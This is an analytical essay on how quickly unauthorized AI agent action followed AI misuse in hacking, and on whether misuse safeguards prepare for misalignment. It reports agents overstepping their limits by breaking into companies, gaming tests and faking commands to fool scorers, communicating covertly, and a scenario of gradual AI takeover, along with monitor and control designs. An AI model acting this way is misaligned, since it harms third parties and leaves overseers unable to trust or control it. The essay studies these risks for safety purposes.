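The gap between the two dangers depends on which events we compare, because neither arrived on a single date. The fairest comparison is between the first known case of each in which an AI agent did most of the work of breaking into a real organization. For misuse, that is the espionage campaign of September 2025. For unauthorized agent action, it is the earliest of Anthropic's breaches in April 2026, if we count a break-in that the model mistook for part of an exercise. If we date the campaign to 15 September, the gap is 198 to 227 days, or about seven months.

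| Sign of misuse | Unauthorized agent action | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Closely directed hacking with Claude, June 2025 | Anthropic's earliest breach, April 2026 | About 10 months |
| Espionage campaign, mid-September 2025 | Anthropic's earliest breach, April 2026 | About 7 months |
| Espionage campaign, mid-September 2025 | Hugging Face break-in, 11 July 2026 | Almost 10 months |
| First model to complete AISI's 32-step attack, April 2026 | Hugging Face break-in, 11 July 2026 | About 3 months |
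| "Critical" rating of GPT-6 Astra, 1 September 2026 | Hugging Face break-in, 11 July 2026 | Unauthorized action came first, by 52 days |

Someone who doesn't count Anthropic's breaches would use the third row. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* called the Hugging Face attack the first publicly known case of AI agents designing and carrying out such an attack on their own. Anthropic's earliest breach had happened about three months before, but the public heard about the Hugging Face attack first.

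The last row shows the risk of waiting for a capability threshold before acting. OpenAI's agents broke into another company seven weeks before OpenAI rated any model "Critical" for cybersecurity. Platformer reported at the time that AI safety experts saw the attack as a sign that OpenAI's models had reached that level.

Further discoveries could change all these figures. The espionage campaign began some time before Anthropic detected it. Finding an older case of misuse would lengthen the gap, while finding an older case of unauthorized agent action would shorten it. The second seems more likely, because security teams have looked for human attackers for decades, whereas developers had much less reason to search old test records for escaped agents before July 2026. AISI is now auditing its past tests. But Anthropic's large review found no cases from before April, which is some evidence that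 its own models had not acted without permission much earlier.

The dates also understate the difference in capability. The spies used a 2025 version of Claude, while the unauthorized actions of 2026 involved newer and more capable models, some of which outsiders could not use. This supports the forecast that misuse becomes possible at a lower level of capability, at least in hacking. But developers run their newest models before outsiders can, so unauthorized actions by AI agents can still follow soon after misuse.

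### A gap too short for taking turns

One way to read these events is that nobody can deal with the two risks one after the other. People who waited for the espionage campaign before starting work on agents that overstep their limits would have had about seven months, or about five if they had waited until Anthropic published its account on 13 November. Either period is hardly enough time to hire a research team, and solving a slow research problem would take far longer.

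Digital Spirits' *What Makes a Warning Shot?* treats the espionage campaign and the later agent incidents as one series of warnings over nine months, and argues that people ignored nearly all of them. The espionage campaign made front pages, but interest did not last. In this account, misuse gave a useful early sign of what agents could do, but people did not act on it.

Even OpenAI, which had the evidence on its own computers, did not react in time. On 8 May, an agent that could not complete a spreadsheet task tried to get around its internet restrictions. By 26 May, agents were reaching the internet and leaving messages for one another, and an internal team noticed some of this. An alert on 27 June led staff to the message board, but they advised that the test did not need to stop. Agents then caused an outage on 4 July. OpenAI made repairs and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. By the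 next day, agents had found a new way to communicate.

The break-in at Hugging Face began 64 days after that first attempt. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts that it should have responded faster to some of the early signs. Its leaders had not understood what the messages between agents meant, so part of the problem was that information did not reach the people who could have stopped the tests.

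Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, thinks the next stage could also come quickly. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, she compares the incident with cases from about six months earlier, in which a single agent typically cheated by editing a test or opening a file of answers. She says the July attack felt "more than 50% of the way" from those cases to a full AI takeover. Hundreds of agents had cooperated for days, and some had sacrificed their own chance of success to get information for the others.

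In late August 2026, Cotra expected that within six months the most advanced agents would probably be able to run a hidden, lasting operation inside an AI company. They might then bring newer models into the operation and weaken the systems meant to detect them. If the company gave AI more and more of its work, the agents could gradually take control of the company, and later of governments and armies that had come to depend on the same systems. She isn't sure people will get another warning as clear as this one.

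Cotra's figure of 50 per cent is her impression after studying the incident closely, and there is no agreed scale for the distance to a takeover. The later steps are also much easier to imagine than to carry out. One commenter on her post listed several ways AI could seize power, such as a robot coup or a threat to use nuclear weapons, and thought most of them would not be available within six months. Cotra's forecast for that period covers only the hidden operation, and she predicts that agents will be able to run it, though they might not do so.

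Another commenter suggested a simpler explanation than "rogue agency". A system that tries very hard to complete a task may find it useful to communicate, hide information or influence whoever judges the result. This is plausible but not very reassuring. Soares makes a similar argument about shutdown, since he expects a capable system to find some things useful whatever its aim. In July, agents that were only aiming for a test score attacked a company that had nothing to do with the test.

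### Limited failures that people could see

The other reading is that these were limited failures of a kind that people can find and correct. All the known cases happened in tests, for which the AI companies and AISI had removed safeguards that customers' models have. When OpenAI later repeated its exercises with the instructions and software that it uses in ChatGPT, the models' tendency to attack the infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also calculated that its existing system for monitoring the agents' reasoning, which it had not switched on for these tests, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

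The agents also showed no sign of a wider plan. According to Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own account and is quoted in Fortune (2026), the agent "wasn't trying to break things" but was exploring what it could do, and was fairly cautious. Anthropic found no evidence in its cases that a model was pursuing a goal of its own. None of its models copied itself elsewhere or deliberately tried to escape, and AISI's agents did not try to break out of their test environment either.

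OpenAI describes a gradual change. It found that agents had cheated in increasingly complex ways during a training run that contributed to its research model, and that training had rewarded the cheating. Unauthorized messages between agents also became more common during training. OpenAI thinks these began because the models had learned to cooperate on tasks that allowed it and then did so on tasks that didn't. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* adds that the company considers the incident a failure of alignment as much as of security.

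This was misgeneralization in a mild sense. The agents' ability to cooperate and find weaknesses carried over to a new situation, but their training to stay within the task often did not. It wasn't abrupt, because unlike the system in Soares's scenario, OpenAI's agents had behaved badly for two months beforehand, and the company has records of it. Some of their safety training also worked during the attack, since a number of agents refused to join in.

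This reading is weaker in its claim that people noticed the failures and stopped them. AISI did, and a human reviewer rejected the malicious code. OpenAI did not stop the attack on Hugging Face. The attack wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, for reasons that Wijk and colleagues could not establish, and OpenAI's first alert in this episode came a week later, when agents were breaking into its own systems. By then, Hugging Face had announced that it had been attacked. Anthropic found its earliest breaches after about three months, and only because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look.

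Some agents also interfered with the records that people would use to investigate them. Wijk and colleagues found that in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they assessed, an agent appeared to run one command but actually ran another. The agents were trying to fool the automatic scorer, and the examples were small and fairly obvious. Cotra points out that more extensive fakes could have been harder to detect. The known incidents are the ones that someone found, so they can't show how often agents avoid detection.

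The damage was limited partly because of which targets the agents chose. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* notes that Hugging Face needed an emergency response but suffered no major damage to its systems or customers. It warns that an attack on a hospital, bank or government agency with weaker security could have done far more damage. AISI says that in several of its cases, the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on alert people.

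### What to expect next

If the first reading is right, agents will soon start to hide from people as well as from automatic scorers, and developers will find hidden operations that have lasted for weeks or months. Unauthorized actions should also begin to cause serious harm outside tests, in products with normal safeguards on. Cotra's forecast runs until about the end of February 2027. If careful searches at the leading companies show that agents still can't maintain a hidden operation by then, her view of the pace will look too pessimistic.

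On the second reading, incidents will become more frequent, but their severity will increase in small steps. As capable agents spread, incidents will happen in more places, often where someone has skipped ordinary precautions. Developers that monitor their agents closely should have fewer incidents and should find early signs in their training records. Newer models should also stop more often when they realize that a target is real. Anthropic's three cases fit that pattern, but they involved different exercises, and Anthropic warns against drawing conclusions from so few.

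The limited evidence since August fits the second reading better. The tool that got into WorkOS took ordinary business data, and there are no reports that it worked with other agents or tried to hide. Știrile ProTV mentions a monitoring site that counts dozens of unintended AI cyberattacks in 2026, which suggests that most were too small to attract much attention. But a well-hidden operation would not appear in such a count, and the evidence covers only a few months.

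The two readings are compatible, since the first is mainly about how quickly unauthorized agent action followed misuse and the second about how serious it was. The first reading is right about the timing. In computer security, a plan to deal with misuse before starting on agents that exceed their limits would already have failed. AISI similarly concludes that harm can now come from capable agents inside a laboratory as well as from people who misuse public models.

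By late November 2026, more than 14 months had passed since the espionage campaign without a known case of abrupt misgeneralization. In hacking, the gap between misuse and abrupt misgeneralization is therefore already at least twice as long as the seven months, and it would be a mistake to use seven months in Cotton-Barratt's formula as the time until a much more dangerous failure.

The incidents still make a short gap somewhat more likely than it seemed at the start of the year. Bengio and colleagues had cited agents' failures on longer tasks as one reason agents could not yet escape human control, but a few months later hundreds of agents kept a joint project going for several days. They used that ability crudely, but a serious attempt to escape control would need it.

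How much more likely depends on whether such behaviour appears suddenly, which investigators can partly determine. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside experts to examine whether misbehaviour emerged unexpectedly or whether particular training runs had reinforced it. OpenAI says the July misbehaviour grew over weeks of training. More cases like that would be evidence that such behaviour arrives gradually. If a much more capable model did something equally serious and investigators found no trace of it in the records of earlier models, that would be the first real evidence from practice for the kind of failure Soares expects.

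## Whether work on misuse prepares for abrupt misgeneralization

In 2023 Dario Amodei suggested to the US Senate that it might be best to approach long-term AI risks through nearer ones that "serve as practice". If he was right, dealing with misuse first has fewer drawbacks than its critics fear, because work against terrorists and hackers would also prepare people for a later failure of the AI systems themselves. From three years of this practice, developers have learned a good deal about security and monitoring, which would help against either danger, but much less about how to keep a system's aims intact as its abilities grow.

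### Which safeguards carry over

Safeguards against misuse differ in whether they would still work if a model lost the aims its developers had trained into it. Limits on what the model can reach would still work, but training that makes it unwilling to do harm would not.

Securing a model's weights against theft also helps prepare for abrupt misgeneralization. Weights are the numbers that training produces and that determine how a model behaves. A thief who copies them can run the model without its owner's safeguards, and a misaligned model that copied its own weights to another computer would escape its owner's control. Anthropic's public log of changes to its safety policy (Anthropic, 2026) describes the defences the company was planning in October 2024. Several people would have to approve access to the weights, nobody would keep that access permanently, and staff would get only the permissions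 their work required. The company would also place fake weights in its systems to catch intruders. These measures would hinder an AI agent as well as a human thief.

It makes sense to stop outside criminals first, but a company that prepares mainly for thieves may be unprepared for a misaligned AI system, which would already be inside the company. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. The previous version had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. An AI agent that helps write a company's own software is in much the same position as a sophisticated insider, and Google DeepMind's safety strategy recommends treating it as an untrusted one.

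Tests for dangerous abilities also help with both problems. A developer that finds its model can plan and carry out a cyberattack learns what a criminal could do with the model and what the model could do by itself. Testers worried about misuse can usually assume that the model is trying its best, but a model with aims of its own might fail on purpose. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that models might have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes, and might recognize tests more often than it believes.

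The timing of the tests matters too. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) normally called for a full assessment after a fourfold increase in "effective compute", which combines computing power with better training methods, or after six months of improvements in ways to draw out a model's abilities. An earlier version had also asked for tests with a safety margin, so that a model that passed would stay safe until its effective compute had grown about sixfold. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that its methods could not predict such a margin with confidence, but it considered the risk minimal because abilities were improving fairly smoothly as models grew. That judgement was reasonable for misuse, but it gives no protection against abrupt misgeneralization, which could happen between assessments.

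Monitoring may be the best example of useful practice. Anthropic's 2024 plans against misuse included a small, cheap model that would scan conversations and pass anything suspicious to a stronger one. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* describes a similar design that OpenAI introduced in August 2026 to watch its own agents. Classifiers flag suspicious activity, and automated investigators then examine the agent's reasoning, its actions and the tools it used. OpenAI wants the system to raise an alert within 30 minutes. A company that had already built a monitor for misuse would need much less work to build one for its own agents.

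An alert also has to reach somebody who can stop the agents, which did not happen at OpenAI before the Hugging Face break-in. Staff can practise passing on such alerts by dealing with ordinary hackers, and can also practise reporting incidents to other companies. But the monitors learn from known kinds of misbehaviour, so a system that suddenly became much more capable than its monitor might hide in ways nobody had thought to look for.

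Of the work on misuse, refusal training does the least to prepare for abrupt misgeneralization. Developers reward a model for refusing harmful requests until it does so reliably, but this protects people only while the model keeps refusing, and Soares expects a very capable system to stop. Filters that block instructions for making pathogens would not help much either, since a system planning a takeover would not need to tell users its plan.

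Still, refusal training could teach researchers something about misgeneralization. When a user gets past it with an oddly worded request, the model's ability to understand language has carried over to an unfamiliar situation, but its trained caution has not. Developers have thousands of these failures to study. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also point to research in which a tiny amount of further training removed a model's safety behaviour. This gives some support to Soares's view that good behaviour can be shallow, but it doesn't show that greater ability would remove it. Companies can respond to a jailbreak by blocking it and retraining the model, but only while they still control the model.

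### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's safety policy is the clearest attempt to act on the idea that work on misuse prepares for abrupt misgeneralization. The first version, from September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels. The third level required stronger safeguards, and a model would reach it if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with a search engine or a textbook, or if it showed a low-level ability to act autonomously.

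Anthropic (2026), explaining a later rewrite of its policy, says it defined the second and third levels in detail but left the fourth and higher ones largely undefined, hoping to fill them in once it had a better picture of more capable models. In the meantime, the policy would push Anthropic's staff to finish important safeguards before a release and encourage competitors to adopt similar rules. When a model crossed a threshold, Anthropic would use the evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act. It already suspected that no company could achieve some of the later safeguards alone, such as protection against misuse by states.

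By 2025 the policy had separate capability thresholds for weapons and for automated AI research.

| Threshold | What a model could do | What Anthropic required |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN-3 | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Safeguards against misuse, and protection of the weights from thieves who do not work for a state |
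| CBRN-4 | Substantially help the weapons programme of a state with moderate resources | Stronger versions of both, which Anthropic had not yet specified |
| AI R&D-4 | Fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic | The same protection of the weights as CBRN-3, and a written case that the risks from misaligned goals were acceptable |
| AI R&D-5 | Dramatically accelerate AI progress | Protection of the weights from states at least, and probably another written case |

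Only the protection of the model weights appears in every row. The safeguards against misuse applied to the weapons thresholds, and the case about misaligned goals to the research thresholds. Anthropic therefore did not expect its work on weapons to deal with misalignment by itself, and expected to need a different kind of evidence about the model's goals and how well people could monitor it.

Anthropic's policy set no threshold for hacking and listed it as an ability that needed further study. Four months later, the company detected the Chinese espionage campaign. By the following spring, Anthropic's own models were breaking into real organizations during tests. So when Anthropic wrote the policy, it didn't foresee which danger would come next, even a few months ahead in a field that people understood fairly well.

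The research thresholds became hard to apply. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the AI R&D-4 threshold, but said that it was becoming difficult to be sure and that the judgement was more subjective than it wanted. It had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold, and it published the one for Opus 4.6 that month. Writing the reports regardless was sensible because the judgement about the threshold might be wrong.

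Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced most of the old structure. Anthropic's assessment of the first two and a half years was mixed. The policy had made the company develop better classifiers against chemical and biological weapons, and Anthropic had introduced its level-three safeguards in May 2025 at a reasonable cost. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar policies within months of the first version. California, New York and the European Union had begun requiring large developers to publish their own plans for catastrophic risks.

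The plan to build agreement through thresholds mostly failed. Anthropic's models passed the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests were not enough to show that it was high. Laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available by the time the studies ended. Because Anthropic was unsure how high the risk was, other companies and governments had little reason to act. Governments had also moved slowly and become more interested in competitiveness.

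This counts against the claim that work on misuse prepares people for abrupt misgeneralization. Biological misuse is easier to test for. If a threshold could not settle the argument there, one is unlikely to settle it for a failure that might produce no evidence beforehand.

Anthropic had also hoped to learn from experience with the early levels what the later ones should contain. When it rewrote the policy, the higher levels were still largely undefined. It thought the strongest safeguards might be impossible without help from other companies and governments, and cited a RAND report that called protection against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". It could have written easier requirements that it knew it could meet, but decided this would defeat the purpose.

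Version 3.0 instead separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It includes a public list of nonbinding safety goals, on which Anthropic will grade itself, and risk reports every three to six months, some with outside reviewers. Critics saw this as a retreat. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, relays a complaint by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin that the company had abandoned its commitment to slow down or stop if it could not show that the risks were under control. In April Anthropic clarified that it was still free to pause whenever it thought it should, but that is weaker than a promise to pause, especially when competitors are catching up.

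### What the risk reports added

Anthropic's risk reports grew out of its work on misuse. The company calls its May 2025 safeguards report a "proto-Risk Report" and says that writing it improved the company's own understanding. By August 2026, the reports covered misalignment before any other danger, in a long argument with eight main claims. Anthropic had learned how to write down why it thought a model was safe, and then applied that method to misalignment.

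But the content of the argument was new. One of the eight claims is that a severe hidden misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely. Anthropic bases this claim partly on its experience with earlier models, experiments in which it deliberately used adversarial training processes, and an assessment of the models' behaviour. One limitation the report lists is that "relevant capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale".

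That limitation could undermine several kinds of evidence at once. Suppose each of those three kinds of evidence would fail to detect a misaligned model one time in five. If the failures are independent, all three would fail together 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 per cent, of the time. Now add a 5 per cent chance that the model's abilities have jumped so far that none of the evidence applies. The chance that all three fail rises to 0.95 × 0.8 + 5, or about 5.8 per cent, mostly because of the jump. These figures are invented, but they show why a company that collected more evidence of the same kinds would remain exposed to abrupt misgeneralization, and why better evidence about whether abilities can jump would help more.

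Outside researchers at METR also concluded that the public version of the August report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, an Associated Press report. METR's investigation drew on about 11 weeks of internal data and interviews with employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and believed that help from AI explained much of the change. One of Anthropic's founders agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was hard to measure exactly how much AI was speeding up the work.

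Five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic declared that it had reached its threshold for accelerated AI research. Under the current policy, this means that AI doubles the rate at which AI capabilities as a whole improve. METR's estimate covers a narrower set of tasks, so the two figures don't measure the same thing. The day before its declaration, Anthropic had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it relied on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed in current models.

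This change matters to anyone worried about a failure without warning. The 2023 policy required Anthropic to act when a model had reached a dangerous level, which works if there is time to respond. Here the company acted on a forecast. According to Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, a Romanian news report, the founders also told investors that they might have to slow the growth in AI capabilities to develop AI safely, particularly if AI itself was driving that growth.

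Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei announced at the end of November that the company was delaying the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its alignment work and the security of its weights. It moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, after moving dozens earlier. It had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision.

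The delay suggests how Anthropic now sees the claim that work on misuse prepares for abrupt misgeneralization. Anthropic worked on misuse and alignment together before training, rather than finishing the misuse work first, and the security improvements served both purposes. Amodei also wants the law to require companies to assess alignment, monitoring and security before they train a new leading model or use it internally. Many misuse safeguards can wait until a company gives outsiders access, but a model whose aims had misgeneralized could do harm well before that.

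### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and governments

OpenAI's policy changed in a similar direction after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Its Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, originally tracked dangerous abilities in hacking, weapons, persuasion and autonomous action. The first three mainly concern what people could do with a model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that in August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that largely dated from 2023. It was also building alignment and security safeguards into earlier stages of development.

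OpenAI said the changes were not only a response to the break-in. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, described a strong sense of urgency about safety across the industry. But the new measures directly addressed what had gone wrong. The company isolated the networks used for risky work, required closer monitoring of advanced models that use outside tools, and added controls during training to discourage deception and attempts to bypass safeguards.

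When OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra its highest rating for hacking in September, it described safeguards against abusive users and, separately, its work on alignment and monitoring. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* defines that rating as the ability, with the right tools and access, to find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. A model with that ability is dangerous whether or not a person chose the target, so OpenAI planned for both misuse and misalignment.

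OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, arranges safeguards by stage of development. Researchers first contain a new model in a closed environment. When employees begin to use it, OpenAI tests its alignment and monitors it closely. When the model is released to the public, OpenAI adds protection against both misuse and misalignment at scale. For the developer, this order is almost the opposite of the misuse-first view, because a new model can act before any outsider can misuse it.

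Google DeepMind made the main additions to its safety framework before the incidents of 2026. The first version, from 2024, was mostly a set of thresholds for dangerous abilities. In February 2025 the company added an approach to models that might deliberately undermine human control, starting with automated monitoring of their reasoning. In September 2025 it extended its safeguards against misalignment to models that could greatly accelerate AI research. Anthropic similarly connected misalignment with automated research, and neither company treated weapons safeguards as a solution to misalignment.

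Governments have followed the misuse-first order more closely. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and made weapons, cyberattacks and crime its priorities, though the institute also studies loss of control and funds alignment research. A few months later, the US government renamed its own institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks, such as hacking and biological and chemical weapons. That standard favours misuse, because a tester can show that a model finds flaws in software but can't show an abrupt failure in a model that doesn't exist yet.

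### How better alignment could make misuse easier

Practice can also make people better at doing something harmful. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that some of the methods developers use to align AI systems plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. They are mainly concerned with AGI, which may take control from people if its aims are wrong. But an AGI that reliably does what its owner wants would give a malicious owner more power than any earlier technology has given anyone.

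The philosopher Simon Friederich argued that this follows from the meaning of alignment, because a fully aligned system does whatever its operators want. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung disagree because the result depends on whose aims the system shares. A system that gave weight to everyone's interests would not help one group dominate the rest. Alignment can also be partial. In principle, a system might be aligned enough not to take over but not obedient enough for a dictator to use in a long, complicated plan. Another might be obedient enough to help in one terrible attack but not aligned enough to be safe.

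They think the practical problem is that anyone can use alignment methods to train a model towards different goals. In one common method, people compare a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. In another, called constitutional AI, a second model makes the comparisons. Companies use both to make their models helpful, honest and harmless. But a more helpful and honest model is also more useful to a criminal, and jailbreaks or further training can remove its harmlessness. "Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback", which introduced the second method, acknowledges that it could make harmful systems easier to train.

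How much this matters depends on who has access. Anyone who can talk to a model can try to jailbreak it, while retraining it requires a service that allows this. Some methods directly change a model's internal activity, for example to make it more honest, and could equally make it less honest. Normally only the developer can use these methods, but if someone steals or publishes the weights, outsiders can use them too. A government could also force the developer's staff to use them.

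Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also distinguish a system whose aims match its owner's only for now from one whose aims change as the owner's do. An owner can carry out a long plan only with the second kind. Safety researchers often want a system that accepts correction, so that people can repair mistakes in its aims. Soares worries that a system will stop accepting correction when it becomes very capable. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that if it keeps accepting correction, a thief or a tyrant can change its aims too.

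OpenAI's latest model guidelines show how companies try to handle this. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that the October 2026 version makes faithfulness to human intent the foundation and also requires models to minimize harm. A model has to work out what users, developers and OpenAI intend and value, rather than follow instructions literally. If training makes a model faithful to intent more successfully than it makes the model minimize harm, the model will be more dangerous when someone tries to misuse it. OpenAI says current models do not yet fully follow the guidelines.

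The argument is a good reason to be careful with some research, but it doesn't show that alignment research as a whole is harmful. Companies already have strong commercial reasons to make models follow instructions. A researcher who studies whether a model's aims survive a large gain in ability might add very little to what a criminal can do with today's models. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept that alignment methods may be worth using even if they always increase misuse risk, depending on how much they reduce the risk of misalignment. They describe their conclusion as speculative and say they examined only a few methods.

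Preventing misuse can also raise the risk from misalignment. A developer might make a model's aims so stable that no user, thief or chief executive could change them, but if training had produced the wrong aims, nobody could change those either. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note this danger in a perfectly robust system. They still consider robustness research promising, because it tries to keep a model's behaviour steady in unfamiliar situations instead of giving people finer control over it. This might be the most relevant kind of misuse research for abrupt misgeneralization, provided the developer gets the aims right to begin with.

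Some measures reduce both risks without this conflict. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung suggest independent assessments before release, legal liability for harm, checks on who buys large amounts of computing power, and less competition between developers. They also recommend AI control, methods for using a system safely even if it works against its operators. Publishing a model's weights is harder to judge because it helps independent safety researchers and prevents a few companies from holding all the power, but also gives attackers the model.

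They expect such social measures to have more influence on misuse than on a sudden takeover. Misuse depends on people's motives, their access to AI and how closely others watch them. Once a system powerful enough to overcome humanity is free to try, laws and institutions can do little. The measures would therefore have to prevent anyone from building or releasing such a system too early, or help people understand it first.

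### How fear of misuse can lead to a race

Suppose the head of an AI company mainly fears what other people would do with AGI, and believes her company would use it more responsibly than any rival. She then has a reason to build it first. She might keep her best models inside the company, release only enough to pay for further research, and try to build a system strong enough to defend against everyone else's. If alignment is difficult, racing like this is one of the worst things she could do, because it leaves less time to solve alignment.

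Amodei described the six-week delay he announced as substantial, since the leading American companies are often only a few months apart and Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind American ones. Six weeks is between about an eighth and a quarter of the American lead over China. Each week of delay reduces protection for people who mainly fear a Chinese dictatorship with AGI, though it may increase protection for those who mainly fear misalignment.

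Suppose, using invented figures, that a delay would reduce the risk of a misalignment catastrophe from 10 to 8 per cent but increase the chance that a ruthless rival gets to AGI first from 20 to 30 per cent. If a rival that got there first would create a permanent dictatorship more than one time in five, the delay would add more than two percentage points of existential risk from dictatorship, which outweighs the benefit. If the probability is lower, the delay is worthwhile.

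The example assumes that the rival could control what it built, which Soares doubts. If he is right, the case for racing to prevent misuse is weaker. But a company could still have a reason to race if it believed it would be more careful about misalignment than its rival. Calvin criticizes Anthropic for saying that "you can't do safety from second place", a claim that could apply to either danger.

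Fear of terrorists, by contrast, gives a company little reason to hurry, because it can keep a model from them by securing the weights, refusing dangerous requests or delaying release. So the racing argument applies mainly to misuse by governments and other companies, and it concerns only the speed of development. Audits, licences, secure models, controls on computing power and better resistance to jailbreaks would help with both problems. Someone could therefore support almost all the same laws as people who worry about misalignment and still disagree with them about the most important question, whether to slow down.

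### When misuse means telling an AI to act

Ngo thinks the distinction between misuse and misalignment is becoming less useful. People currently use AI as a tool, but they will misuse capable agents by telling them to do something on their own. Once instructed, an AI system attacking a power station on someone's behalf might do exactly what a misaligned system would do. The two cases would then differ only in how the attack started, and Ngo doubts that safety work should be organized around that difference.

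Ngo supports this with several pairs of similar technical problems. Monitoring users requires much of the same equipment as monitoring AI systems. Somebody might plant a backdoor that makes a model behave very differently when given a particular phrase, and a deceptive model might change its behaviour similarly when it detects an opportunity. In both cases, researchers have to find the rare input that reveals the problem. Two AI systems could also pass each other hidden messages that lead one of them to do harm, which Ngo compares to a jailbreak where the harmful input comes from an AI system instead of a person.

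He thinks that for governments, who is involved matters more than whether a human or an AI is in charge. States have probably made most of the worst biological weapons, though people usually discuss these weapons in connection with terrorists. Publishing a model's weights could help a terrorist, but it might also help people defend themselves against a hostile state, which would have powerful AI anyway. A misaligned system on one isolated server poses a very different problem from one that an army uses everywhere.

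Ngo therefore proposes to plan for "misaligned coalitions", groups of humans and AI systems that try to seize power illegitimately. A terrorist group or a company that breaks the law could be one. Either the humans or the AI systems might be in charge, and it might be that nobody knows which. He would consider a coalition's size, since small ones become more dangerous when powerful AI is widely available and large ones when a few people or organizations control it. He also hopes this approach will stop the AI safety field from splitting into groups that each worry about only one of these dangers.

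The hacking incidents of 2026 support his point about defence. When an AI tool took data from WorkOS, the company had to stop the same intrusion whether the researcher had lost control of the tool or sent it deliberately. OpenAI's choice of similar monitors for agents also fits his claim that much of the work overlaps.

But the first step can still matter a great deal, because some defences work only if a person gave the order. The model can refuse it, a company can close the account, and the police can make an arrest. The prospect of prison may also discourage the next attacker. The comparison with backdoors is also incomplete, because a backdoor is a hidden trigger that someone put there. Abrupt misgeneralization could affect a model's behaviour in many situations as its abilities grow, without a trigger for researchers to find.

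If Ngo is right, the misuse-first view still holds for attacks in which people do most of the work, such as a novice making a pathogen with advice from an AI system. Developers would still have reason to put safeguards against such attacks in place before releasing a model, and legislators could also start with those safeguards.

The case for dealing with misuse first would be much weaker for attacks that an AI system carries out by itself. A system that could carry out such an attack for a criminal would already have much of the ability it needed to do so for its own reasons, so waiting to prepare for the second case would make little sense. Work on misuse could help people detect and contain the attack in both cases, but researchers would still have to find out why a system's aims fail when its abilities do not.
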